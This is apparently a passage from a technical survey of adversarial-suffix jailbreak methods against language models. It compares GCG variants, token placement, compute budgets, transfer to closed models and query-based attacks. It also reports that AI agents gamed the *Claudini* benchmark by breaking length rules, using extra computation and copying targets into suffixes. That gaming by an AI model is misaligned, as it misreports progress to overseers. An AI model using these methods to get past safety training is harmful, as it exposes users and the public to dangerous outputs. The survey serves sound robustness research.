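The weakness is that when a model always refuses, the search has no compliant reply to move towards. According to *Claudini* (2026), a comparison of 33 published attacks, the original method scores four replies at each step. One of them is a seed reply, presumably included to provide an example of compliance. Scoring candidates this way also takes about four times as many forward passes per step as using the ordinary loss.

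### Choosing among the swaps

GCG changes one token per step, even when several of the swaps it has just tested would help. I-GCG ranks the tested swaps by loss and combines the best ones. In the earlier two-token example, the best swaps from "fog tin" were "oak tin" and "fog sea". GCG keeps the first, while I-GCG also tests "oak sea", which makes both changes. Swaps that each lower the loss can raise it when combined, so I-GCG runs the model on each combination before accepting one.

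Jia and colleagues combined up to seven swaps. Testing the combinations added few tests to a batch of 256 and lengthened a step only from 5.41 to 5.50 seconds. Success on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 54% to 72%, again with a limit of 1,000 steps, and the average run fell from 510 steps to 418. Combining swaps also lets the search escape some local minima, such as "tin tin" in the earlier example.

The remaining change in I-GCG is to find a suffix for an easy request first and start every other search from that suffix. This change alone raised success to 68% and cut the average run to 180 steps. With all three changes, I-GCG succeeded on all 50 requests in an average of 55 steps, and the total time fell from 38.3 hours to 4.2 hours. The 4.2 hours matches 55 steps for each of the 50 requests, so it seems to leave out the search for the starting suffix. That search could take another hour and a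 half.

MAC, by Zhang and Wei, smooths the gradient over time. Each step's shortlist comes from a running average:

m_t = μ m_{t−1} + (1 − μ) g_t

With MAC's default μ of 0.4, the current gradient has a weight of 0.6, the previous one 0.24 and the one before that about 0.1. Because earlier gradients count too, a token that looks good only because of a quirk of the current suffix is less likely to reach the shortlist. When Jia and colleagues ran MAC on Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 28 of 50 requests (56%), compared with 27 for GCG.

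TAO-Attack changes how the shortlist ranks tokens. GCG's predicted gain is the distance from the current token's embedding to the new one's, multiplied by how well that move lines up with the downhill direction. A token can therefore score well by being far away, even if most of the move is sideways. Suppose downhill is due east. A token three units east and four north has a predicted gain of 3, and a token two units east and half a unit north has a predicted gain of 2. GCG ranks the first token higher, although it lies 53 degrees off course and the second lies only 14 degrees off.

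TAO-Attack first keeps the tokens whose direction is closest to the negative gradient, then samples from them, favouring those with larger predicted gains. In the component test, this raised the success rate from 55% to 65%, which would be two more requests out of 20.

The complete TAO-Attack did much better than I-GCG when both started from the same fixed suffix and had up to 1,000 steps. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, TAO-Attack succeeded on 92% of requests in an average of 305 steps, while I-GCG succeeded on 68% in an average of 604. Each step took longer with TAO-Attack (6.1 or 7.1 seconds, depending on the loss, compared with 5.7 for I-GCG), but the attack as a whole took over a third less time. On Qwen2.5-7B, both methods succeeded every time, but TAO-Attack needed 21 steps and I-GCG needed 66.

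Jia and colleagues had reported 82% for I-GCG without its special starting point, while Xu and colleagues measured 68%. This 14-point gap is almost as large as the gain from combining swaps. The use of different judges may explain part of the gap. Both teams checked replies by hand at the end, but Jia and colleagues first filtered them with GPT-3.5, while Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo.

### Moving the tokens

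GCG puts all its tokens after the request. Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SlotGCG*, tested whether this is the best place. For each of 50 harmful requests, they inserted five tokens at every possible position in turn and ran 100 steps of GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The end of the request never gave the lowest loss, and the best position varied by request.

Running a search at every position takes too much computation for a practical attack, so SlotGCG predicts which positions will work. It inserts a placeholder token at each one, runs the model once and measures attention, the weight the model gives each earlier token when it processes a later one. A position's score is the attention its placeholder receives, in the upper half of the model's layers, from the tokens that the chat software adds just before the reply. SlotGCG then allocates more of its tokens to positions with higher scores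 and runs GCG on those tokens as usual. Choosing the positions adds about 0.2 seconds.

The gain depended heavily on the model. Success rose from 52% to 80% on Llama-2-7B and from 56% to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, but stayed at 86% on Mistral-7B and 68% on Qwen-2.5. Successful runs on Llama-2-7B also took an average of 41 steps instead of 138. The baselines may be slightly low, because a run ended as soon as GPT-4 classified a reply as harmful. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes happened with a marginal reply, ending a search that might have succeeded later.

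In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) made a simpler change by moving the whole block of tokens in front of the request. They ran GCG in both positions on 100 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The "either" columns count a success if the same tokens worked in front of the request or after it.

| Model | Optimised in front | In front, tried in either | Optimised after | After, tried in either |
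|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Neither position is consistently better. Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that testing a single position underestimates the risk, but the attacker also gets two attempts per request in their "either" columns. A fairer comparison would give the fixed-position attack a second attempt too, for example with a suffix from a new search.

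On Llama-2-7B, placing the block of tokens in front of the request did slightly worse than using a suffix, while spreading the tokens through the request helped a great deal. On Qwen2.5 the pattern was reversed. The best placement therefore seems to depend on the model, and a defence tested only against suffixes could miss attacks that put their tokens elsewhere.

### Making each step cheaper

Probe sampling (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a small draft model for much of the candidate testing. It compares the draft model's predictions with the target model's during the search, and relies more on the draft model when they agree.

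Suppose the draft model has a fourteenth of the target's parameters. Running all 512 candidates on it takes about as much compute as 37 runs of the target. If the search then tests only the best 64 on the target, the step takes the equivalent of about 101 runs instead of 512. However, this filtering may discard a swap that would have worked. In Jia and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, probe sampling succeeded on 56% of requests, about the same as GCG. Hayase and colleagues' GCQ uses a local model in a similar way to reduce the number of queries to a remote target.

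The predicted gradients of Ciosek and colleagues save the backward pass instead, with a linear formula in the model's internal activations h:

gradient ≈ A h + b

The attacker fits A and b in advance on a small set of prompts and has to refit them for each new model or objective. The activations come from a middle layer, so the forward pass can stop there.

Ciosek and colleagues also tested the formula on attacks that alter embeddings directly rather than searching for real tokens. On Qwen3-4B, a single step succeeded on 12.6% of HarmBench requests with the exact gradient and 6.8% with the predicted one. But the predicted gradient allowed about 60 attempts per second, compared with 5 for the exact gradient, so it produced 532% more successes per second.

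Repeating the step made the gap in success rate much larger. Ten steps raised success to 35.6% with exact gradients and lowered it to 3.9% with predicted ones. GCG checks the exact loss at each step, which keeps prediction errors from building up and helps explain why the same formula did not lower its success rate.

### Better continuous searches

GBDA and PEZ did badly in 2023, but later continuous methods have closed much of the gap. Geisler and colleagues applied projected gradient descent to language models in 2024. Their method gives every token in the vocabulary a weight at each suffix position. After each update, it moves the weights to the nearest non-negative values that add up to 1. For example, if an update changes two weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.3, the projection subtracts 0.1 from each, leaving 0.8 and 0.2.

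As with GBDA, a blend of tokens with a low loss can still turn into a useless suffix. ADC, by Hu and colleagues (2024), reduces the blending gradually. It keeps a running average, w, of how many target tokens the model gets wrong, and allows about 2^w tokens to have any weight at each position. A position can blend 32 tokens when w is 5, two when w is 1, and only one when w is 0. The search therefore explores widely while it is far from the target and works with almost real text by the time it gets close. By default, ADC runs 16 searches in parallel. It checks the real tokens at every step so it can keep the best suffix found so far.

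### The same compute for every method

These gains are hard to compare because the papers use different step limits, judges and starting points, and a step takes more computation in some methods than in others. *Claudini* removes most of these differences by giving every method the same limit of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. On a model with seven billion parameters, that allows about 286,000 forward evaluations, slightly more than a full GCG run uses.

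Every method also has the same task, which is to use 15 tokens to make a model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The task involves no harmful request or refusal, so it measures only how well each method searches. The researchers removed most features designed for jailbreaks, such as refusal penalties and judges.

*Claudini* ran every method at its default settings, then used Optuna, a standard tuning program, to try 100 settings for each of 25 methods on Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives the average loss on new targets across five models. *Claudini* uses the name I-GCG for a different method, by Li and colleagues (2024), which weakens the part of the gradient that passes through the model's normalisation layers. It calls Jia and colleagues' combination of swaps MC-GCG.

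| Method | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' I-GCG | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| The same, LSGM variant | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| Combined swaps (MC-GCG) | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| TAO-Attack (shortlist only) | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| Probe sampling | 4.10 | not tuned |
| Projected gradient descent | 4.44 | not reported |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |

At default settings, GCG ranks eighth of 33 entries. Tuning alone lowers its loss to 3.26, which matches untuned TAO-Attack and almost matches the best untuned entry. The advantage of combining swaps shrinks from 0.55 to 0.06 once both methods are tuned. When a paper compares its own tuned method with GCG at default settings, the reported gain can therefore come mostly from tuning. Tuning doesn't explain all of the progress, however, because MAC and the method from Li and colleagues still clearly outperform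 tuned GCG.

Tuning results can also be misleading. Tuning ADC on Qwen-2.5-7B improved its result on that model from 8.62 to 5.24 but made its results on the four other models worse.

The methods that use no gradients rank low. The four that *Claudini* classes as gradient-free are 22nd, 27th, 28th and 30th, and BEAST, a beam search that also uses no gradients, is 29th. The gradient gives an attacker who has the weights a useful shortlist of substitutions, and skipping it saves very little compute. *Claudini* counts a backward pass as twice the compute of a forward pass, so computing the gradient takes less than 1% of a GCG step with 512 candidates.

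Jia and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap on actual jailbreaks. Without special starting suffixes, a gradient-free random search succeeded on 50% of requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, and their own gradient-based method succeeded on 82%. Both reached 100% when they started from a suffix that had worked on another request, so a good starting point can evidently make up for the lack of a gradient.

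For the same reason, the ranking can't be used to judge methods whose main contribution lies outside the search. SlotGCG ranks 26th, but the test includes no request for it to place tokens in. GCG with the REINFORCE objective ranks 31st, but the researchers had replaced its judge with a count of matching tokens. A sampled reply will almost never match a random string, so this count gives the search almost no guidance.

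### Attacks designed by AI agents

*Claudini* is mainly about whether AI agents can design better attacks. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, the published methods' code and results and let it write, test and revise new methods without supervision. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the strongest published method had a loss of 4.02 on new targets at its default settings and 2.45 after tuning, while Claude's best method had a loss of 0.26. If these are averages per token, as their size suggests, the typical target token had a probability of about 2% with the published method at its default settings, 9% after tuning and 77% with Claude's method.

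Claude's method had an average loss of 1.85 across all five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. But on Llama-2-7B its loss was 4.49, worse than GCG with default settings (4.15) or after tuning (3.05), even though Claude had used that model during development.

The gains came mainly from recombining known parts. Claude's best method combines ADC with Li and colleagues' gradient scaling, a small change to how ADC adds up the losses of its parallel searches, and new settings. Kimi K2.6, a model from another developer, independently arrived at nearly the same combination, which had a loss of 0.24. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the training targets was 2.12, versus 0.12 with the full library. The few new ideas mostly helped searches escape local minima, for example by replacing some tokens at random when a search stops improving. Agent-designed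 attacks also outperformed the published ones against two models hardened against misuse.

The agents also gamed the benchmark. In a separate run, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried many random seeds, and started each search from the best suffix of the previous one, which gave it far more computation than the budget allowed. The training loss fell to 0.028, but these tricks did not help on new test cases.

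OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a different shortcut within eight attempts. The suffix was longer than the target, so the model could copy the target into the starting suffix. This gave a test loss of 0.04, lower than any genuine method's, without improving the search, and the researchers excluded it from the main comparison. They could detect Claude's tricks by testing on held-out targets, but not this one, because copying works on any target. Researchers therefore also have to control how each search starts to compare search methods fairly.

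## Replaying a suffix on other models: when transfer works and when it fails

When an attacker builds a suffix on one model and replays it on another, the search uses only the first model's loss and gradient, so it doesn't select for suffixes that work on the second. The attack succeeds on the second model only if the search happens to find something that affects both.

Earlier work gave some reason to expect transfer. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found single patterns of tiny pixel changes that made an image classifier mislabel most pictures, and the same patterns also fooled other classifiers. For language models, Zou and colleagues cite Jones and colleagues, who built three-token prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic text. About half of those prompts also worked on davinci-002, a later OpenAI model.

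### One suffix for many requests and models

A universal suffix has to lower the loss on many requests, so the search adds up the losses:

L_total(s) = L₁(s) + L₂(s) + … + L_m(s)

Here s is the suffix and L_j is the loss on request j, measured against a target opening that repeats that request. In an example with invented numbers, the model is again trained to refuse to recite poetry. The suffix "fog tin" has a loss of 3.0 on a request for a poem about the sea and 2.0 on a request for a limerick, for a total of 5.0. Changing it to "oak tin" gives losses of 2.4 and 2.9, and changing it to "fog sea" gives 2.6 and 1.8. A search on the poem request alone would keep "oak tin", but the universal search keeps "fog sea" because its total is 4.4, compared with 5.3 for "oak tin".

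The shortlist of swaps comes from the sum of the gradients. Zou and colleagues scale each gradient to the same length before adding them, because otherwise a request with a gradient ten times longer than the others would determine most of the shortlist. They don't scale the losses, so one request can still dominate the final choice among candidates.

The search starts with a single request and adds the next one only when the suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than optimising for every request from the start. A likely reason is that an arbitrary suffix fails on all 25 requests, and swaps that help with one often make another worse, so the summed gradient gives little guidance. A suffix that already works on one request probably has some tokens that help with the next. The early steps also take less computation because they test each candidate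 on only a few requests.

The same sum can include losses from several models, so 25 requests and four models give each candidate 100 losses. Losses from different models are easy to add because each is a single number, but a gradient has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. If entry 812 stands for "fog" in one model and "ing" in another, adding the two entries is meaningless, so the models need the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Vicuna and Guanaco, the open chat models that Zou and colleagues used, share a tokenizer because both are fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA. A method that searches in embedding space can't combine models this way because each model has its own embeddings.

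An attacker can replay a suffix on a model with a different tokenizer. The attacker sends text, and the target's tokenizer splits it, perhaps turning the original 20 tokens into 26 different ones. It is surprising that suffixes can still work after this, because each token was chosen for its exact effect.

A suffix that works on new requests won't necessarily work on new models, because new requests to the source model still go through the weights the search used.

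### The 2023 test on closed models

Zou and colleagues built three universal suffixes, each on 25 harmful requests. Two came from separate runs on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and the third from a run that also included Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. They made a fourth by joining the three. The table gives success rates in per cent on 388 other requests. All the models are from 2023 or earlier, and the companies have since replaced them many times.

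| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two built on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three joined | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Success with any of the four | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The running text of the same paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, so later accounts of this result don't always agree.

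The last row gives the success rate for an attacker who can try up to four suffixes on each request. If successes on GPT-4 were independent, three suffixes with rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% would together succeed on 65% of requests. At least one of the four worked on only 46.9%, so they must have worked largely on the same requests. A fifth suffix from the same source models might have added little.

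The PaLM-2 figures are less comparable because they use eight sampled replies per prompt, which allows up to 32 chances per request in the "any" row. If every reply had the same independent chance of complying, a rate of 4.7% per reply would be enough to produce the table's 31.7% over eight replies.

Joining the suffixes made the attack succeed much more often on GPT-3.5 but less often on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the longer prompt and responded with a request for clarification, which counts as a failed attack even though it isn't a refusal.

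The 2.1% success rate on Claude 2 is about eight of 388 requests. Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface was blocking some requests before the model saw them, so the filter may explain part of the low rate.

Zou and colleagues also tried rewording the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds on each and got nearly all of them to work with the suffix attached. They don't say how often the reworded requests worked without the suffix, so it's hard to know how much it contributed.

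### Transfer between open models

Suffixes built only on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, which have the same training data and a similar design. Zou and colleagues also tested their multi-model suffixes on six other open models, counting the best of the three suffixes for each model. Several models complied with close to 100% of requests, but ChatGLM-6B complied much less often.

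Some of these results are weak evidence that the suffixes transfer. On Pythia-12B, asking the model to start with an affirmative phrase also worked nearly 100% of the time. Pythia is a pretrained model without refusal training, so a suffix had little to overcome. Another of the six, Stable-Vicuna, is a version of Vicuna.

### How a better suffix can transfer worse

During the run on four models, Zou and colleagues tracked how well the current suffix worked on closed models. In the first half, the loss fell steeply and transfer improved. In the second half, the loss kept falling, though more slowly, but transfer got worse.

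They suggest that the search was overfitting. Once a suffix reliably makes the source models comply, further reductions in loss may come from details specific to those models, such as the exact probability they assign to the last few words of the target. Swaps that exploit these details can replace tokens that also worked on other models.

For the main test, Zou and colleagues used the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps, so they may have passed over some that transferred better. Because an attacker can't tell from the loss which suffixes transfer best, they have to test suffixes from different stages of the run on the target model. A search method that reaches a lower loss than GCG, as many later versions do, also won't necessarily produce suffixes that transfer better.

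### Later tests found much less transfer

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy repeated the experiment with the combinations of source models that had worked best for Zou and colleagues. They ran three independent searches for each combination and averaged the results. They measured how much the suffix increased the success rate, and used Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to judge success.

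The suffixes did not transfer to models trained on people's preferences between replies, using reinforcement learning from human feedback or similar methods. Models trained for safety only with supervised fine-tuning were easier to attack, and suffixes from various sources worked on them. A suffix that succeeded on these models also tended to work on new requests, including those from five other safety benchmarks.

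Differences in how models are trained suggest that a suffix's success on lightly trained open models is a poor guide to its success on others. But these differences don't fully explain which models are vulnerable, because Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both of which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran GCG separately on Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, with 20 requests, 500 steps and 100 tokens. They replayed the suffixes from each model on seven others, using HarmBench's 200 standard requests, and judged success with HarmBench's classifier. Suffixes from Llama-3 succeeded 18.4% of the time on average, and those from Llama-2 20.5%.

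Strong targets explain only some of the failed transfers. GPT-4 complied with about 6% of requests and Gemma-7B with 1% or less. But a suffix that gets past a well-defended model can evidently also fail on a weaker one. The suffixes from Llama-3 worked only 17.8% of the time on Vicuna-7B, which GCG can break almost every time when it searches on Vicuna itself.

The results varied widely between runs. On Llama-3 itself, three runs averaged 31.5% with a standard deviation of 27.6 points, so one run could easily do several times better than another. On GPT-3.5, the average was 46.8% and the standard deviation was 17.9 points.

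The choice of requests also mattered. Yang and colleagues tested the suffixes built on Llama-3 on two more sets of harmful questions. Average success across the seven targets was about 38% on AIR-Bench, which draws on regulations and company policies, and 8% on WildAttack, which collects questions from real attacks. On GPT-3.5, the rates on HarmBench, AIR-Bench and WildAttack were 46.8%, 41.7% and 0.7%. Their tables don't show how often the models answered the same questions without a suffix, so the models might have answered some of the AIR-Bench questions anyway. Meade and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by counting only the increase over the success rate without a suffix.

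### Averages, best results and repeated attempts

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a 2024 workshop paper, seems to contradict these findings. It reports that GCG suffixes are inherently universal and transferable, even when the search used only one model and one harmful request. The best of 50 suffixes built on Llama-2 worked on 92% of all requests. The set also contained suffixes that succeeded 86% of the time on Mistral, 56% on Vicuna and 50% on GPT-3.5.

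Both claims can be true of the same suffixes. Suppose that 45 out of 50 suffixes each succeed on 5% of requests and the other five each succeed on 60%. A researcher who reports only the best suffix would get a success rate of 60% and conclude that suffixes transfer. A researcher who averages three suffixes drawn at random would get 5% nearly three times out of four, and would then conclude that they don't.

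If researchers choose the suffix with the highest score, that score will also tend to overstate its true success rate. If 50 suffixes all had a true success rate of 30% and the researchers tested each on 50 requests, the best would typically score about 45% by luck. They could reveal the exaggeration by testing the chosen suffix on requests they hadn't used to select it.

To find the suffix that works best on a closed model, an attacker has to test candidates on that model. Testing 50 suffixes on each of ten requests takes 500 queries, and this uses the target's replies to guide the attack, even if only to choose from a fixed list.

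The next table compares the results for ordinary GCG on two targets that several of these studies have in common.

| Study | Source models | What the figure measures | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna | Better of two suffixes | source | 34.3% |
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes | source | 86.6% |
| *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks* | Llama-2 | Best of 50 suffixes | 56% | 50% |
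| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2 | Average of three runs | 18.7% | 57.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3 | Average of three runs | 17.8% | 46.8% |

For GPT-3.5, the studies disagree much less than their conclusions suggest. Yang and colleagues' average from Llama-2 is higher than the best of 50, perhaps because they used 20 requests and longer suffixes. For Vicuna, taking the best rather than the average could make a large difference. The results for GPT-4 also agree less, with about 6% in Yang and colleagues' tests and around 30% for single suffixes in 2023. Yang and colleagues used a version from November 2023, and Zou and colleagues had told OpenAI about the attack before publishing, so OpenAI may have made the model more resistant by then.

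The studies also judged success differently. Zou and colleagues sometimes relied on human judgment, while the later studies used classifiers, which may score vague or confused replies differently. If 30 of 100 replies to a suffix open by complying, but half of those contain nothing usable, the measured success rate may be 30% under one judge and 15% under another.

### What the source and the target might share

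Zou and colleagues attributed their high success rate on GPT-3.5 to Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's replies. With image classifiers, attacks transfer much better between a model and a copy trained on its outputs than between independent models. Zou and colleagues also found that suffixes built on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across closed models. If their explanation is right, these suffixes should be more successful on Claude in particular, but we can't confirm that from an average over several companies' models.

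Yang and colleagues' results count against this explanation. Their suffixes came from Meta's Llama chat models, which Meta did not build as copies of ChatGPT, yet GPT-3.5 was still the most vulnerable target. If Vicuna's training had made it respond to suffixes much as GPT-3.5 does, the suffixes should also have succeeded at similar rates on both models, but those from Llama-3 succeeded 17.8% of the time on Vicuna and 46.8% on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 may just have been easy to attack. The comparison is imperfect because Yang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3.5 released in January 2024, almost a year newer than the one in the first study.

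Another possibility is that separately trained models represent refusal in similar ways. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activations that is strongly associated with refusing, and removing it makes the model refuse less often. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports mapping this direction from one model to another and removing the mapped direction from the second model. This raised attack success about as much as removing the second model's own refusal direction did. It worked for three pairs of models, whichever model in the pair the direction came from.

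One of the pairs was Mamba and Mistral, which have quite different designs because Mamba processes text without attention. Removing the direction mapped from Mamba raised attack success on Mistral to 60%, compared with 27% for a random direction. Most of the replies were coherent, so the model hadn't merely broken down.

This supports a common basis for transfer only indirectly, because the researchers had a map between the two models' activations, while a suffix has to affect the target through ordinary text. Two models could represent refusal in almost the same way and still react differently to the same odd tokens.

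*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks* applies this idea to the search. It argues that some suffixes switch off a "safety feature" instead of merely forcing the target opening, which would explain why a suffix built for one request works on others. It therefore adds a term to the loss that rewards suffixes for switching off this feature. The success rate on Llama-3 rose from 2% with ordinary GCG to over 56%, and the same suffixes worked on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5, 36% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o.

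Refusal may depend on more than a single safety feature, however. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) compares removing one refusal direction with removing up to seven. Removing several instead of one raised attack success on HarmBench from 0% to 59% on Llama-2-7B and from 15% to 88% on Llama-3-8B. If refusal depends on several directions, a suffix might suppress enough of them to get past its source model but not enough to get past another.

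A suffix might also work by taking attention away from the harmful request. Using attention to place tokens, as SlotGCG does, helped on two Llama models but not on Mistral-7B or Qwen-2.5. If attention is part of the mechanism, these differences could limit transfer. The results are only weak evidence for this, because Jeong and colleagues were testing token placement on each model.

### Targets that demand too much

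Yang and colleagues argue that GCG's objective is a major reason suffixes fail to transfer. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the source model begin its reply with one exact phrase, although the model would often word a compliant reply differently. Many of the suffix's tokens can go toward forcing that wording, and those tokens may not help on another model.

They divide the loss into three parts:

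L = L_start + L_tail + L_pattern

L_pattern is the loss on the chosen target minus the loss on the opening the model actually gives when it complies. The remaining loss consists of the loss on the first few tokens of that opening, which largely determine whether the model complies, and the loss on the rest.

Suppose the attacker's target is "Here is a poem about the sea", with a loss of 4.0. The model would comply, but it is more likely to start with a title, "Waves at Dawn", which has a loss of only 0.5. L_pattern is the difference, 3.5. If the first two tokens of the title account for 0.1 of its loss, L_tail is the remaining 0.4. Only 0.1 of the target's loss of 4.0 concerns the choice between complying and refusing, but GCG keeps trying to reduce all of it.

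Measurements on Llama-3 fit this account. When the model answered harmless questions, the average loss on the first ten tokens of its own replies was between 0.04 and 0.24. GCG's loss on its target stayed well above this range even when the attack succeeded, so the target was still an unnatural way for the model to begin a reply. Models also gave much higher probability to particular formatting, such as certain line breaks and bold type, and the full loss penalises a target that is formatted differently.

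The choice of opening may matter a lot. *SOM Directions are Better than One* reports that ordinary GCG succeeded on 1.9% of HarmBench requests on Llama-3-8B, and *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks* reports 2% for Llama-3. Yang and colleagues got 31.5% with an opening that suited the model better, but they also used more tokens than usual.

Their own method makes two changes to the objective. The prompt explicitly asks for the target opening, so a compliant reply would naturally start with it, and the loss covers only the opening's first two tokens. They also put the adversarial tokens before the request, because two target tokens were enough for the search in that position but not when the adversarial tokens came after the request. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

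| Model attacked | GCG, from Llama-3 | New method, from Llama-3 | GCG, from Llama-2 | New method, from Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model itself | 31.5% | 85.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 87.5% | 25.3% | 81.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 88.2% | 18.7% | 82.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 72.2% | 57.3% | 80.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0% | 58.8% | 32.3% | 67.0% |
| The other Llama model | 2.2% | 21.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
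| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 10.7% | 1.0% | 15.8% |

Average transfer rose from 18.4% to 50.3% with Llama-3 as the source model and from 20.5% to 49.9% with Llama-2. The request for a particular opening accounts for most of the increase. Used alone, it raised the two averages to 44.8% and 49.3%. Shortening the loss alone lowered them slightly, to 14.1% and 18.6%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to removing an unnecessary constraint, but directly requesting an affirmative opening is itself a simple jailbreak. Their tables don't include the request without the optimised tokens, so its separate contribution is unknown. In Zou and colleagues' test, a similar instruction without a suffix had little effect on GPT-3.5, which suggests that the optimised tokens matter for that model. The weaker open models might respond more strongly to the instruction alone,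 as Pythia did.

Computing the loss over fewer target tokens improved transfer mainly to models that were harder to jailbreak. Prompts optimized on Llama-3 succeeded on Llama-2 21% of the time when the loss covered two target tokens, compared with 2.5% when it covered the whole target. On Qwen2-7B, the success rate stayed near 87% regardless of how many tokens the loss covered.

The new prompts transferred well to models with weaker safety training than the source's and poorly to those with training as strong or stronger. The over-constrained target therefore explains why ordinary GCG did so badly on models like Vicuna, but not why GPT-4, Gemma and the other Llama model resisted both methods. The newest models attacked in these transfer tests, GPT-4o and Qwen2-7B, date from mid-2024, so the rates don't show how models released in 2025 and 2026 would respond.

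Yang and colleagues also compared what the models wrote. With a GCG suffix from Llama-3, Llama-2 answered one harmful request but began with a title instead of the target opening. Vicuna replied that the text was hard to understand, and GPT-4 asked for clarification. Even when ordinary GCG suffixes worked on another model, its response often didn't reproduce the exact words, which fits with Hayase and colleagues' failure to transfer any exact strings. When models complied under the new method, they consistently began with the target opening.

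### A suffix as a starting point

A suffix that fails on a new model may still be a good starting point for a search on that model. Liu and colleagues use suffixes this way in DeGCG, which requires the weights of the model being attacked. DeGCG first searches on one model with a single general token, such as "Sure", as the target output. It then continues on another model, using the full target opening for each request. The two stages together take 500 steps, the same number as the ordinary GCG run used for comparison.

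On Llama-2-7B, ordinary GCG succeeded on 19.5% of 159 HarmBench requests. The table shows the success rate when the search on Llama-2 instead began with a suffix from another model.

| Model that supplied the suffix | Suffix from ordinary GCG | Suffix from the one-token search |
|---|---|---|
| Starling-LM | 12.6% | 29.6% |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 28.9% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 23.3% | 25.2% |

The one-token search gave a better starting point in every case. Starting from the suffix that ordinary GCG found on Starling-LM was worse than starting without a transferred suffix. These results agree with Yang and colleagues' view that a long target output makes a suffix more specific to its source model, although the gap for OpenChat is only about three requests. The gains also appeared when the source and target models had different tokenizers.

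Starting GCG from another model's suffix did not always help. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 84.4% of requests on Mistral, but the rate fell to 81.8% when it started from a Starling-LM suffix and 78.6% when it started from an OpenChat suffix. Suffixes optimised on several models and replayed without further search succeeded on 84.1% of requests on Mistral but only 15.9% on Llama-2.

The best starting point for Llama-2 was a one-token suffix found on Llama-2 itself, which led to a success rate of 39.0%. Liu and colleagues developed this into a version that alternates between the one-token target and the full target. With 100 adversarial tokens, it succeeded on 52.2% of requests, compared with 43.4% for ordinary GCG. They also repeated a finished 20-token suffix four times to make 80 tokens and searched for another 500 steps. This succeeded on 54.7% of requests, compared with 34.6% for a single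 500-step search with 80 tokens, but the repeated suffix had twice as many search steps.

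## Greedy search guided by the target's own scores

Each GCG step uses the gradient to narrow the many possible token swaps to a shortlist, then runs the model on a few hundred candidates from that shortlist and keeps the best. Hayase and colleagues point out that only the narrowing needs gradients. Testing a candidate requires only its loss, which an attacker can get from a remote model if the provider returns enough log probabilities.

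But sending every GCG candidate to an API would be expensive. In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the 256,000 queries in a full run would cost $18 for a single request to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Computing the loss would have taken even more queries because OpenAI returned only a few scores. A practical query-based attack therefore needs to filter candidates without using the target's gradients and send far fewer of them to the API.

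### Filtering on a proxy, testing on the target

Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), designed by Hayase and colleagues, uses a local proxy model to filter candidate prompts. Each step makes many random one-token changes to a prompt, computes the proxy's loss for each, and sends only the candidates with the lowest losses to the target. In their tests on an OpenAI model, they filtered 8,192 candidates to 32 at each step. GCG tests 512 candidates per step on the target, so GCQ makes a sixteenth as many queries per step, but it also runs the proxy thousands of times on the attacker's own hardware.

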